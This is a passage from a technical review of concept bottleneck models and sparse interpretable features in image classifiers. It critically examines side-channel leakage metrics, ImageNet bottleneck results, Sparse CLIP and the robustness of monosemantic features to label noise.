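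Debot and Marra therefore separate two properties. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow how it gets from its inputs (concepts and side channel) to the class. It has representation interpretability to the extent that its predictions depend only on things people can interpret, here the concepts. A linear layer that puts all its weight on one unnamed neuron has functional interpretability but no representation interpretability. A deep network that receives only hard concepts has representation interpretability but no functional interpretability.

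The two properties can conflict even when the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is true, a function known as XOR. A linear layer computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" if the result is positive. To be correct when one or neither concept is true, it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive and b to be negative. Adding the first two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive. The layer therefore wrongly answers "yes" when both concepts are true. With a side channel, one neuron can represent "only the first is true" and another "only the second is true", and the linear layer can add them. Requiring a simple last layer has then moved the XOR computation into neurons that people can't interpret.

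To measure this reliance, Debot and Marra run the model twice. In the second run, they replace the side channel's contents with a value that does not depend on the image, such as their average over the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which the predicted class stays the same. Suppose a model identifies all four species correctly with its side channel, but calls every tricoloured blackbird "red-winged" without it. Its answer changes for a quarter of the images, so its score is 75%.

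The score is tied to the accuracy ceiling. When the two runs agree, either the full model is wrong or the model without its side channel is right. With hard concepts, the second of these can't happen more often than the ceiling allows, so

accuracy ≤ ceiling + (1 − SIS)

With the blackbirds, a model with a score of 95% can be at most 75 + 5 = 80% accurate, however it is trained. If the list of concepts is incomplete, each point of accuracy above the ceiling requires at least one point of dependence on the side channel.

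Havasi and colleagues' older completeness score divides the information that the concepts contain about the class by the information that the concepts and the image contain together. For four equally common species, identifying the bird takes 2 bits. The three concepts supply 1.5 bits on average, so the completeness is 75%. The score measures how much information the concepts could provide, whether or not the model uses it. Debot and Marra point out that a linear layer could ignore complete concepts and take its answer from an unnamed neuron, and the completeness would still be 100%.

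A model can score well on SIS without using its concepts. If 80% of the faces in a dataset are young, for example, a model that always predicts "young" without its side channel could score about 80%. The result also depends on what replaces the side channel's contents, since a network may perform poorly when given an average vector that did not appear in training.

The estimate is also less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. For an example score of 60% on 1,000 test images, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. They base it on Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²) for n images. Setting this bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. The usual normal approximation gives ±3.0 points, which is also wider than the printed interval. With Hoeffding's inequality,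 a 95% interval of ±2 points would take about 4,600 images.

### Penalising the side channel

Debot and Marra then trained five designs, including concept embedding models, on two tasks. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive, using the remaining attributes as an incomplete list of concepts. In the other task, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits' identities, so the list was complete. The researchers used hard concepts and did not use class errors to adjust the concept predictions. This blocked the usual routes for leakage, so any extra information had to pass through the side channel.

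Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even flexible models on the digit task, where the side channel was unnecessary. These models still used the side channel because nothing in their training discouraged its use. Concept embedding models were among those tested, so the result also undermines the claim that they avoid the trade-off.

To discourage this reliance, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

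loss = class loss + α × concept loss + β × (difference between predictions with and without the side channel)

A larger β makes the model depend less on the side channel. On the digit task, flexible models could then be highly accurate while depending almost entirely on their concepts. On CelebA, raising the score lowered accuracy, as one would expect when concepts are missing. The penalty also made models respond better to corrections. It improved the score more than two earlier methods, including one that randomly switches off the side channel during training.

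Among models with a linear last step on CelebA, the most accurate one trained without the penalty reached 84.94%, and the most accurate one trained with it reached 84.75%. For classifying a face as young, many of the largest weights in the first model were on unnamed neurons, while the largest weights in the second were on concepts such as grey hair. The 0.19-point loss is tiny, but it is the smallest among many settings of the penalty and doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by removing the side channel. The researchers disabled the side channel with an average vector in models trained without the penalty and a specially learned one in models trained with it, so some of the improvement in the scores may come from the better replacement vector.

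On the digit task, the linear model could be accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both. This conflict partly reflects how Debot and Marra set up the task, although they present it as a consequence of using a simple last step. Their model decides separately for each possible sum whether it is the answer, and a linear layer cannot do that for a sum in the middle of the range. If the model instead picked the sum with the highest score, a linear layer could add the digits perfectly. For digits a and b, it could give each sum s the score s × (a + b) − s²/2. With 3 and 4, the sum 7 scores 49 − 24.5 = 24.5, while 6 and 8 both score 24. Another readable design, which used logical rules, also failed at first but became nearly perfect on both measures when the researchers supplied rules from a decision tree. When the concepts are complete, then, choosing the right kind of last step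 may often resolve the conflict.

### Whether a partly concept-based model is worth having

A defender of side channels can accept all this and still argue that a model which uses concepts for most of its decisions is better than one which uses none. Some researchers also dispute that all leakage is bad, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) makes clear. Complete lists of concepts are rare, and someone who needs to identify tricoloured blackbirds won't accept a model that is wrong about half of the birds with red shoulders.

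This is a reasonable position as long as the model's owner reports how much the model depends on the side channel, which can be measured for each photograph as well as on average by comparing the two runs. A birdwatcher could see that the answers "crow" and "yellow-headed blackbird" stay the same without the side channel, but "tricoloured blackbird" changes. She would then know that the listed concepts are enough to justify the first two answers, and that the third depends on something she can't see. An average score of 75% would not show that every change concerned the same species. In medicine, the affected cases might be the rare or difficult ones for which doctors most want an explanation.

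Even an unchanged answer shows only that the concepts would have been enough, since the side channel may have produced the same answer independently. The test also can't detect leakage inside soft concepts or a "leg colour" neuron that actually responds to the species. A useful report would therefore state whether the concepts are hard, how accurate they are, and how accurate the model is with the side channel off. The last figure is the right one to compare with an ordinary network's accuracy to find out whether relying on concepts lowers accuracy, but most comparisons of side-channel models have used the accuracy with the channel on.

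## Whether accuracy is preserved on ImageNet and in large pretrained models

Unlike CUB, ImageNet has no concept labels, and labelling its 1.2 million training photographs for 4,500 concepts would take more than five billion yes-or-no answers. Researchers have therefore used other models to supply the concepts, usually with help from CLIP. ImageNet's size also makes it a harder test, since restricting a model to concepts helps most when training photographs are scarce.

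### Concepts from a language model

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a photograph and a phrase into vectors of the same dimension. Training brings a photograph's vector close to its caption's vector, so the cosine between the two vectors can measure how well almost any phrase matches a photograph. A photograph of a red-winged blackbird might score 0.28 for "red shoulder patch" and 0.15 for "yellow head".

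In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues used such scores to build Label-free CBM, a concept bottleneck that needs no hand-labelled concepts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3, lists visual features for each class, and a program removes near-duplicates.
2. CLIP scores the training photographs against every phrase on the list.
3. A linear layer on top of a frozen network learns to reproduce these scores, so that each of its neurons stands for one phrase. The frozen network doesn't have to be CLIP.
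4. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

"Sparse" means that most of the weights in the last layer are exactly zero. Training penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets a weight to zero unless it reduces the classification error enough to offset the penalty. This leaves each class with a fairly short list of weighted phrases.

When a language model lists concepts for a bottleneck without having seen the photographs, it can include some that no photograph shows. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that such lists for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". A neuron with one of these names can still help the classifier, which suggests that a bottleneck's accuracy may not depend much on what its concepts mean.

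### Why random words can match real concepts

Write z for the n activations of the frozen network. The concept layer is linear, so the K concept scores are Tz, where T has one row of weights for each phrase (ignoring biases). If K is at least n and the rows point in enough different directions, some matrix T⁺ recovers the activations from the scores. For any class weights W,

Wz = (WT⁺)(Tz)

The left side is an ordinary linear classifier, and the right side is a concept bottleneck with the same class scores. The equation holds whether or not the phrases make sense. For example, the blackbird's activations were 4 for red patch and 2 for black plumage. Suppose the score for "pizza" is their sum, 6, and the score for "lawsuit" is their difference, 2. If "red-winged blackbird" has weights of 1 for pizza and 0.5 for lawsuit, its score is 1 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, the same as with the original weights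 of 1.5 for red patch and 0.5 for black plumage.

De Santis and colleagues built a Label-free CBM for ImageNet with 4,523 concepts on top of a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. Without the sparsity penalty, the concept names would have barely restricted the classifier. They also review earlier evidence of this problem. Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that classifiers using random words could be about as accurate as those using real concepts. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues recovered a network's original accuracy from an untrained concept layer once it had nearly as many neurons as the network had features.

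Sparsity makes this harder, because a class limited to five scores can't reconstruct 2,048 activations from them. But training can still pick the five most useful scores out of several thousand, so even random phrases give accuracy well above chance.

### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. An ImageNet classifier with 5,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5.

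NEC can be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, however varied the photographs are. De Santis and colleagues prefer the number of contributing concepts (NCC). They multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 5, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the four largest add up to 9.6, so the NCC is 4, while NEC would count all six concepts.

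NCC averages this count over all images and classes. On ImageNet, 999 of the 1,000 classes are wrong for any given photograph, so an NCC of 5 doesn't guarantee a short explanation for the class the model picks. Comparing accuracy at a limited NCC is still much better than comparing it with no limit.

Srivastava and colleagues also introduced a new bottleneck, VLG-CBM, which uses labels from Grounding DINO, a program that searches a picture for any named object or part. To save computation, VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in photographs of the classes for which the language model listed it, so the concept labels reveal information about the class. If the language model lists "red shoulder patch" for the red-winged blackbird but omits it for the tricoloured one, VLG-CBM labels every photograph of a tricoloured blackbird as having no red patch, and the neuron for that concept learns to tell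 the two species apart.

Limiting the number of concepts doesn't prevent leakage if the concept labels already reveal the class. De Santis and colleagues showed this on CUB by replacing the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". With these phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5. When they instead had Grounding DINO search all the photographs for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts. With real concepts and an NCC of 5, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 76.7% for the original network. They did not run this corrected version on ImageNet because they estimated that it would take about 300 days on one GPU.

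### Concepts from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues thought that lists of concepts written in advance might leave out what a classifier needs or include concepts it can't learn from the available photographs. Their method, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), instead starts with features that the network has already learned.

A sparse autoencoder first separates the network's activations into features, and the researchers discard those that are almost never active. They then show GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, ten photographs that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it for a short description that doesn't name a class. After merging descriptions that mean the same thing, the researchers have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 photographs. They use these labels to train a new concept layer and then add a sparse linear classifier.

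Training a new neuron on labels for "red shoulder patch" ties it more closely to those words than using the autoencoder's feature directly, which would have required no labelling. The feature's description is only a guess about what it responds to. The labels are far from perfect, though. On CUB, GPT-4.1 matched the human attribute labels 69% of the time when it was given 25 photographs in a grid, and 74% when it was given one at a time. These figures probably understate its accuracy, because the human labels are themselves noisy. Labelling ImageNet one photograph at a time would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

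In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) still used a language model to list the concepts, but improved the process. Their method, PS-CBM, gives GPT-4o the name of each class and a few varied photographs of it. PS-CBM then merges concepts with nearly identical patterns of CLIP scores and assigns the merged concept to every class that had either one. "Two wings" can therefore belong to both birds and aeroplanes, while "beak" belongs only to birds. A photograph gets a positive label for a concept if its CLIP score for that concept is high enough and the concept is assigned to its class, so PS-CBM's labels also depend on the class.

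### The results on ImageNet

The table compares these methods with an unrestricted linear classifier on the same network's features. It also includes DN-CBM, a 2024 method that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP and names each feature after the word with the closest text vector. Zhao and colleagues used a version of ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP, and De Santis and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

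| Method | Tested by | Limit on concepts per decision | Total concepts | Bottleneck | Unrestricted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Zhao and colleagues | No fixed limit | About 4,600 | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| VLG-CBM | Zhao and colleagues | No fixed limit | About 4,300 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DN-CBM | Zhao and colleagues | No fixed limit | 8,192 | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| PS-CBM | Zhao and colleagues | No fixed limit | About 2,400 | 74.0% | 72.6% |
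| Label-free CBM | De Santis and colleagues | NCC of 5 | 4,523 | 62.2% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | De Santis and colleagues | NCC of 5 | 2,648 | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | De Santis and colleagues | Average for NCCs of 5 to 30 | 4,523 | 69.1% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | De Santis and colleagues | Average for NCCs of 5 to 30 | 2,648 | 73.6% | 76.2% |

The approximate counts are calculated from what Zhao and colleagues call concept-efficient accuracy, which is accuracy divided by (log_k m)^0.25. In this formula, m is the number of concepts and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish the classes, which is 10 for ImageNet. PS-CBM has an accuracy of 74.0% and a score of 54.6%, so (log₁₀ m)^0.25 = 74.0/54.6 ≈ 1.355, and m is about 2,400. Rounding makes these estimates uncertain by around 6%. PS-CBM therefore needs many more concepts for ImageNet than the average of 545 across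 eleven datasets that Zhao and colleagues emphasise.

The score also penalises long lists very lightly. At the same accuracy, a model with 49,000 concepts would score only about 8% lower than one with 2,400.

M-CBM gives the clearest evidence of a remaining loss of accuracy. It was by far the most accurate bottleneck under a strict limit, but was still four percentage points below the original network. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), a news article about the work, De Santis says a trade-off remains and that "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours". According to the article, the method uses only five concepts for each prediction, but five is an average and accounts for only 95% of the total contribution.

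Some of the four-point loss probably comes from imperfect concepts and labels. De Santis and colleagues tested an open model, InternVL3.5, in place of GPT-4.1 to describe and label the features. With the same network and the same NCC limit of 5, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer descriptions, so more of them merged and only 1,768 concepts remained. The researchers hope that a better labeller than GPT-4.1 might reduce the remaining loss.

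Even M-CBM's accuracy doesn't come entirely from the meaning of its concepts. On CUB, it was more accurate with real concepts than with random words at NCCs of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either at NCCs of 10 or more. De Santis and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy at higher NCCs to leakage. The more favorable average over NCCs of 5 to 30 is therefore weaker evidence about concepts than the result at an NCC of 5. They ran the random-word test only on CUB, so no one knows how much leakage contributes to M-CBM's 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

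### Bottlenecks that beat the linear probe

PS-CBM was more accurate than the linear probe on ImageNet and on all ten of the other datasets that Zhao and colleagues tested. This looks like strong evidence against a trade-off, but the likely explanation has little to do with concepts. PS-CBM projects CLIP's features onto concept scores and then applies a linear classifier. If the projection is also linear, as it is in M-CBM, the two steps together are equivalent to a single linear classifier on CLIP's features:

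W(Tz) = (WT)z

A linear probe could have the weights WT, so the best possible linear probe must be at least as accurate as PS-CBM. The probe in the comparison scored 1.4 points lower, presumably because of how the researchers trained it or because the concept labels gave PS-CBM useful extra supervision. As with Koh and colleagues' multitask model, extra labels can raise accuracy even if the bottleneck itself reduces it.

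Zhao and colleagues argue that PS-CBM's small number of concepts reduces the risk of leakage. This is consistent with the algebra above, although 2,400 concepts is more than twice the 1,024 numbers in this CLIP model's output. But having fewer concepts doesn't help if the labels depend on the class. PS-CBM needs the random-word test that VLG-CBM failed, and Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

Limiting the number of concepts can lower accuracy considerably. DN-CBM also beat the linear probe in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, with 73.1%, but when De Santis and colleagues tested it on the same kind of CLIP network with an NCC of 5, its accuracy was 46.7%. The two teams trained their models separately, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the limit. Still, a difference of 26 points suggests that the higher figure depends heavily on small contributions from more features than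 anyone could follow.

*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou et al., 2026) shows even more directly that accuracy is weak evidence about a model's concepts. Its model gives each concept a trainable attention query, which learns which parts of the image to focus on, and compares the resulting image vector with CLIP's vector for the concept's phrase. On CUB it reached 89.1%, against 85.5% for a linear probe on the same CLIP network. The probe had no attention layers, so this isn't a controlled test of the bottleneck. The model also averaged 90.0% across the datasets, against 87.1% for a probe with a lightly fine-tuned image encoder, so it is at least a strong classifier.

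The researchers then removed the part of the training objective that raises the scores of the right concepts. Accuracy barely changed, but the concepts became much less relevant. They measured relevance by asking GPT-4o whether the highest-scoring concepts applied to the photograph:

| Dataset | Accuracy with concept training | Accuracy without | Relevant concepts with | Relevant concepts without |
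|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 89.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 89.1% | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| CUB | 89.1% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 37.6% |

Training the model to use relevant concepts slightly improved its accuracy. But the version whose explanations were mostly wrong was almost as accurate, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model is using its concepts. Zhong and colleagues report that their model beat an earlier bottleneck, HybridCBM, on ImageNet with 200 to 1,000 classes. That comparison doesn't show how far either model is from an unrestricted classifier.

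Another approach is to adjust the concepts' vectors, since the vector for a phrase may not point in quite the direction the classifier needs. In *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025) let the vectors move during training, within limits meant to preserve their meaning. They prove that in a simplified model of the data, their algorithm reaches zero loss while the classifier becomes more interpretable. On image benchmarks, they report better accuracy and much less computation than existing explainable methods. The limits matter because if the vector for "red shoulder patch" can move far enough to separate the red-winged blackbird from the tricoloured one, the phrase no longer describes it.

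### Fewer concepts for smaller tasks

Bottlenecks come closer to the accuracy of unrestricted classifiers when there are fewer classes. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a bottleneck by adding features one at a time from a large pool of sparse autoencoder features. It first trains an unrestricted classifier, the teacher, on the same frozen network. In each round, it finds the images where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's and looks for regions that affect the teacher's output but not the bottleneck's. From the features active in those regions, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.

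Across six image datasets with between 7 and 102 classes, the bottleneck used 145 features on average and was only 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Four of the datasets were small subsets of ImageNet, such as ten breeds of dog, but the researchers did not test all 1,000 classes. The bottleneck needed the most features on skin lesions, where it took 135 to reach 90% of its final accuracy.

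AnyBottle can also use fewer features for easy photographs. During training, it randomly drops features from the end of the list, so the classifier learns to work with the first two, the first ten or all of them. In one example, it recognised a gorilla with 90% confidence using two features, but needed 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95% confidence.

Adding features at random again worked surprisingly well, with an average loss of 2.1 points using 231 features, compared with 0.4 points using 145 for the full method. Careful selection clearly helps, but much of the accuracy comes from having a few hundred features of a powerful network, whichever they are. An automated system names the features only at the end, and Stammer and colleagues say that people still need to check the names. The small loss is therefore evidence that a classifier can rely on few features, and weaker evidence that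 those features match human concepts.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

The bottlenecks above leave the large pretrained network unchanged. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed how CLIP is built and trained it from scratch. In ordinary contrastive training, CLIP receives a batch of photographs and captions, computes the cosine between every photograph and every caption, and multiplies the cosines by a learned number called the logit scale. Training raises the probability of matching each photograph with its own caption.

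Qin and colleagues kept this objective but added a ReLU, so no output can be negative, and widened the output from 768 numbers to 55,296. They did not give the model a list of concepts or add a separate penalty for active outputs.

The outputs became sparse anyway, perhaps because their values cannot be negative. In ordinary CLIP, two vectors can have a cosine of zero even if they are active in the same positions. For example, (4, 2) and (−1, 2) have a cosine of zero because 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 0. Without negative values, every product is zero or more, so a photograph of a blackbird and a caption about soup can have a cosine of zero only if no position is active in both vectors. The 55,296 available positions leave plenty of room for this.

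The ReLU also makes the individual axes matter. Ordinary CLIP's training depends only on the cosines between embeddings, which stay the same if all the embeddings are rotated together. In Sparse CLIP, most rotations would produce negative numbers, which the ReLU doesn't allow.

In small experiments with 15 million image–caption pairs, the two changes worked only when combined. Adding the ReLU without widening the output reduced accuracy, and widening without the ReLU didn't improve it. Two alternatives to the ReLU, a direct penalty on activity and a rule that kept only the 512 largest values, made the outputs sparse from the start of training. Both gave lower accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

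For the main experiment, they trained ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs. They produced two sparse versions, Sparse and Sparse+, by capping the logit scale at different levels, since a lower cap makes the outputs sparser. For a typical input, about 365 of the 55,296 outputs (0.66%) were active in Sparse and about 260 (0.47%) in Sparse+.

They compared these with an ordinary dense version. Most of the tests were zero-shot, meaning the model compares a photograph with a phrase for each class without having been trained on that dataset's labels.

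| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general classification datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, one of the six | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six fine-grained or scene datasets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Classifying an object inside a given box | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |

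Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can gain interpretability without losing accuracy. This fairly describes the classification averages, but the full results are mixed. Sparse lost 0.9 points on ImageNet and more on retrieval. The ImageNet loss is similar to the 0.6 points ALOE lost when it converted SigLIP2 and DINOv3. Sparse's half-point gain on the general datasets comes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.9%. The average on the other five datasets fell from 76.6% to 76.4%.

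Retrieval got worse as the outputs became sparser, while box classification got better. Qin and colleagues suggest that sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, which would help them classify a box around a single object but hurt them on captions that mention several things, such as a blackbird, a fence and a cow. This explanation fits both results, but they haven't tested it. In the small experiments, a very low cap on the logit scale also reduced accuracy considerably, so a model can be made sparse without losing accuracy only up to a point.

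### Sparse training compared with an added autoencoder

The usual alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on an already trained CLIP model. Qin and colleagues tested one from Prisma, an open-source toolkit, by replacing CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.6% on the general datasets and from 71.1% to 69.5% on the fine-grained ones. On ImageNet it fell from 68.8% to 67.5%.

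The paper presents this loss of 1 to 2 points as a reason to prefer sparse training. However, the autoencoder was for ViT-B/32, a much smaller model, and was trained only on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the autoencoder lost 1.3 points and Sparse CLIP lost 0.9, which isn't a large difference between two such different models. A fair comparison would add an autoencoder to the dense ViT-L/14 from the same experiment. The loss also matters only if the predictions must depend on the autoencoder's features.

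Sparse CLIP's wider output gives its image encoder 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains come from sparsity or from these extra parameters. In the small experiments, widening alone didn't help, which is some evidence that the extra parameters aren't the cause.

Memory during training is a bigger problem, because contrastive training needs the outputs for the whole batch at once. At two bytes per number, the outputs for 10,000 photographs take up about 15 megabytes in ordinary CLIP and 1.1 gigabytes in Sparse CLIP, and the captions need as much again. An output 72 times as wide as ordinary CLIP's was the largest the researchers could fit on graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. The problem mostly disappears after training, because storing 365 active values and their positions takes about 1.5 kilobytes, roughly the same as ordinary CLIP's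 768 numbers.

### What the Clarity score measures

To compare the interpretability of the features, Qin and colleagues used a score called Clarity, which comes from the SemanticLens work on automated tests. For each feature, it takes all the images that activate the feature, even weakly, and measures how similar they are to each other. If e(x) is the vector that OpenAI's original CLIP model gives image x, then

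clarity of a feature = average of cos(e(x), e(x′)) over all pairs of images that activate it

If three photographs activate a feature and the cosines between them are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its clarity is 0.7. The model's score is the average over all features that are active for at least two images. The results were:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Photographs from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the dataset | 0.485 | 0.422 |
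| Prisma autoencoder | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| Sparse+ | 0.559 | 0.557 |

Sparse CLIP did better on both datasets and used nearly 90% of its features, compared with about half for the autoencoder. But the models again differed in size and training data, so sparse training may not be the reason. The score also doesn't show whether a person would notice a difference of 0.03 or 0.04.

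Clarity measures how similar the CLIP embeddings of a feature's images are, which isn't the same as whether people can see what the images have in common. For example, people would immediately recognise the concept behind a feature that responds to anything red. But fire engines, tomatoes and a red-winged blackbird's shoulder have very different CLIP embeddings, and the cosines between them might average 0.45. A polysemantic feature might respond to ten photographs of blackbirds and ten of car tail-lights. If the cosines are 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between them, its clarity is (90 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4)/190 ≈ 0.59, which is higher than the red feature's.

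The score has some value, since SemanticLens's measures tracked human judgments fairly well on other models. But Qin and colleagues did not test whether people understand Sparse CLIP's features, and an automated score based on CLIP might be biased towards features from a model trained in nearly the same way.

### Whether this is concept alignment

Sparse CLIP has an unusual advantage in naming features because its image and text encoders share the same 55,296 outputs. A feature that responds to pictures of dogs should therefore also respond to the word "dog". Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. This method doesn't work directly for an autoencoder trained on CLIP's image encoder. Even when other researchers trained autoencoders on CLIP's images and text together, most features responded only to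 images or only to text.

Many of the names look right. For example, the "dog" feature responded to photographs and logos of dogs, and to the word "dog". Other features are harder to describe with one word. One responded to British money, buildings and food, but the words that activated it were mostly names of cities. Another responded to both dog roses and their fruit, rose hips. The researchers also tracked features through training, and found one whose name changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham". They report that the words and images matched for most features, but this was their own judgment.

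They connected Sparse+ to a language model, which did about as well as one connected to dense CLIP, or better, on four sets of questions about images. They then tested the names in a more useful way, by changing the features. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they switched off the features that responded most to the name of the correct class and turned up those for another random class. The language model's descriptions moved away from the first class and towards the second. When they changed many features or turned them up too far, the descriptions often broke down.

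This shows that the features affect the output roughly as their names suggest, which is better evidence of interpretability than Clarity. Sparse CLIP is still not concept-aligned in the usual sense, because no one chose the concepts in advance. Training encourages each neuron to respond to few things, and people have to find out afterwards what those things are. The captions push the features towards things that people write about, so the features are closer to human concepts than sparsity alone would ensure. But few captions mention a red shoulder patch, so a birdwatcher who wanted a neuron for it might find only a "blackbird" neuron that responds to the patch along with the rest of the bird.

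## Whether alignment improves robustness and human understanding

A network that does well on a standard test can still fail on blurred photographs or learn poorly from a dataset with many wrong labels. Test scores also don't measure whether people understand the network. Alignment could improve robustness or human understanding even if it doesn't change test accuracy. Researchers have tried to align networks by giving each neuron a single meaning, training them to match human judgments about images, and tying neurons to named concepts. A benefit from one method may not extend to the others.

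### Learning from wrong labels

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether monosemantic features are more robust than polysemantic ones. Their polysemantic features came from a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled images by contrastive learning, which rewards a network for giving two altered copies of one photograph similar activations and different photographs dissimilar ones. To get more monosemantic features, they either added a ReLU to the output during training, so that no activation could be negative, much as Qin and colleagues later did with CLIP, or trained a sparse autoencoder on the finished network.

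They then trained a linear probe on each set of features, after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. The test labels stayed correct. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, the probes had these accuracies:

| Wrong training labels | Polysemantic | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
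| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A probe can learn even when 90% of its labels are wrong, because the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Among photographs of one class, 10% keep the right label and each wrong label appears on about 0.9%, so the right label is still the most common.

With correct labels, the monosemantic features gave no advantage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, non-negative training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The largest gain, 13.7 points, came from an extreme case. With 10% wrong labels, the gains were 2.2 and 2.3 points on ImageNet-100 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain may be chance, because the non-negative features' accuracy there rose from 52.8% with correct labels to 53.9% with 10% wrong labels.

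Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on clean images and tested them on images with added noise or from different domains. Both kinds of monosemantic features did better than the polysemantic ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise.

The researchers also fine-tuned the whole network on only 10% of ImageNet-100's labelled images. Keeping its features non-negative raised validation accuracy by 3.9 points. It also lowered accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the network was memorising less. With wrong labels, the same kind of fine-tuning gained up to 11.9 points.

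### Why monosemantic features might resist noise

To explain these gains, Zhang and colleagues use a single-neuron version of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input has two concepts with strengths x₁ and x₂, and the label records which one is stronger. A monosemantic neuron stores x₁, while a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. With correct labels, the polysemantic neuron is better because the sign of x₁ − x₂ shows which concept is stronger.

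They measure how well a neuron separates the two classes by

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the neuron's average values in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. Wrong labels mix the classes, which brings the averages together and widens the spread within each class. The polysemantic neuron's averages start further apart, so mixing widens its spread more. Zhang and colleagues prove that its J falls faster, and that the monosemantic neuron has the higher J once at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

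However, this reversal seems to come from the choice of measure. J divides by both standard deviations, σ₀ and σ₁, so doubling all of a neuron's values halves its J, even though a linear classifier could cancel the doubling by halving one weight. Dividing by √(σ₀σ₁) instead avoids this problem. With 40% wrong labels in the paper's model, J is about 0.77 for the monosemantic neuron and 0.72 for the polysemantic one, but the corrected measure gives about 0.25 and 0.33. By the corrected measure, the polysemantic neuron still separates the classes better, so the proof doesn't explain why monosemantic features did better in the experiments.

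A simulation with 40 concepts and 20 neurons supports the explanation more directly. Polysemantic features were more accurate without noise, and monosemantic ones were more accurate when inputs were noisy or 90% of the labels were wrong. But each concept was present in 80% of the inputs, far more often than most visual concepts appear in photographs.

The gains could also come from sparsity. If only a few features are active for each image, a classifier may have fewer ways to fit wrong labels, whatever the features mean. Both methods that Zhang and colleagues used make features sparse, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

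Their measure of monosemanticity is also narrow. It is the proportion of a neuron's activating images that come from the most common class. Like Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity index, it would give a perfect wing detector a low score on CUB. Zhang and colleagues found that the most active neurons had higher scores for images that a probe classified correctly than for those it misclassified. This is unsurprising, since a neuron that responds mostly to one class helps to identify that class. The experiments are good evidence that sparse, class-specific features resist label noise, but weaker evidence that features with meanings people recognise do.

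### Looking at the same parts of a picture

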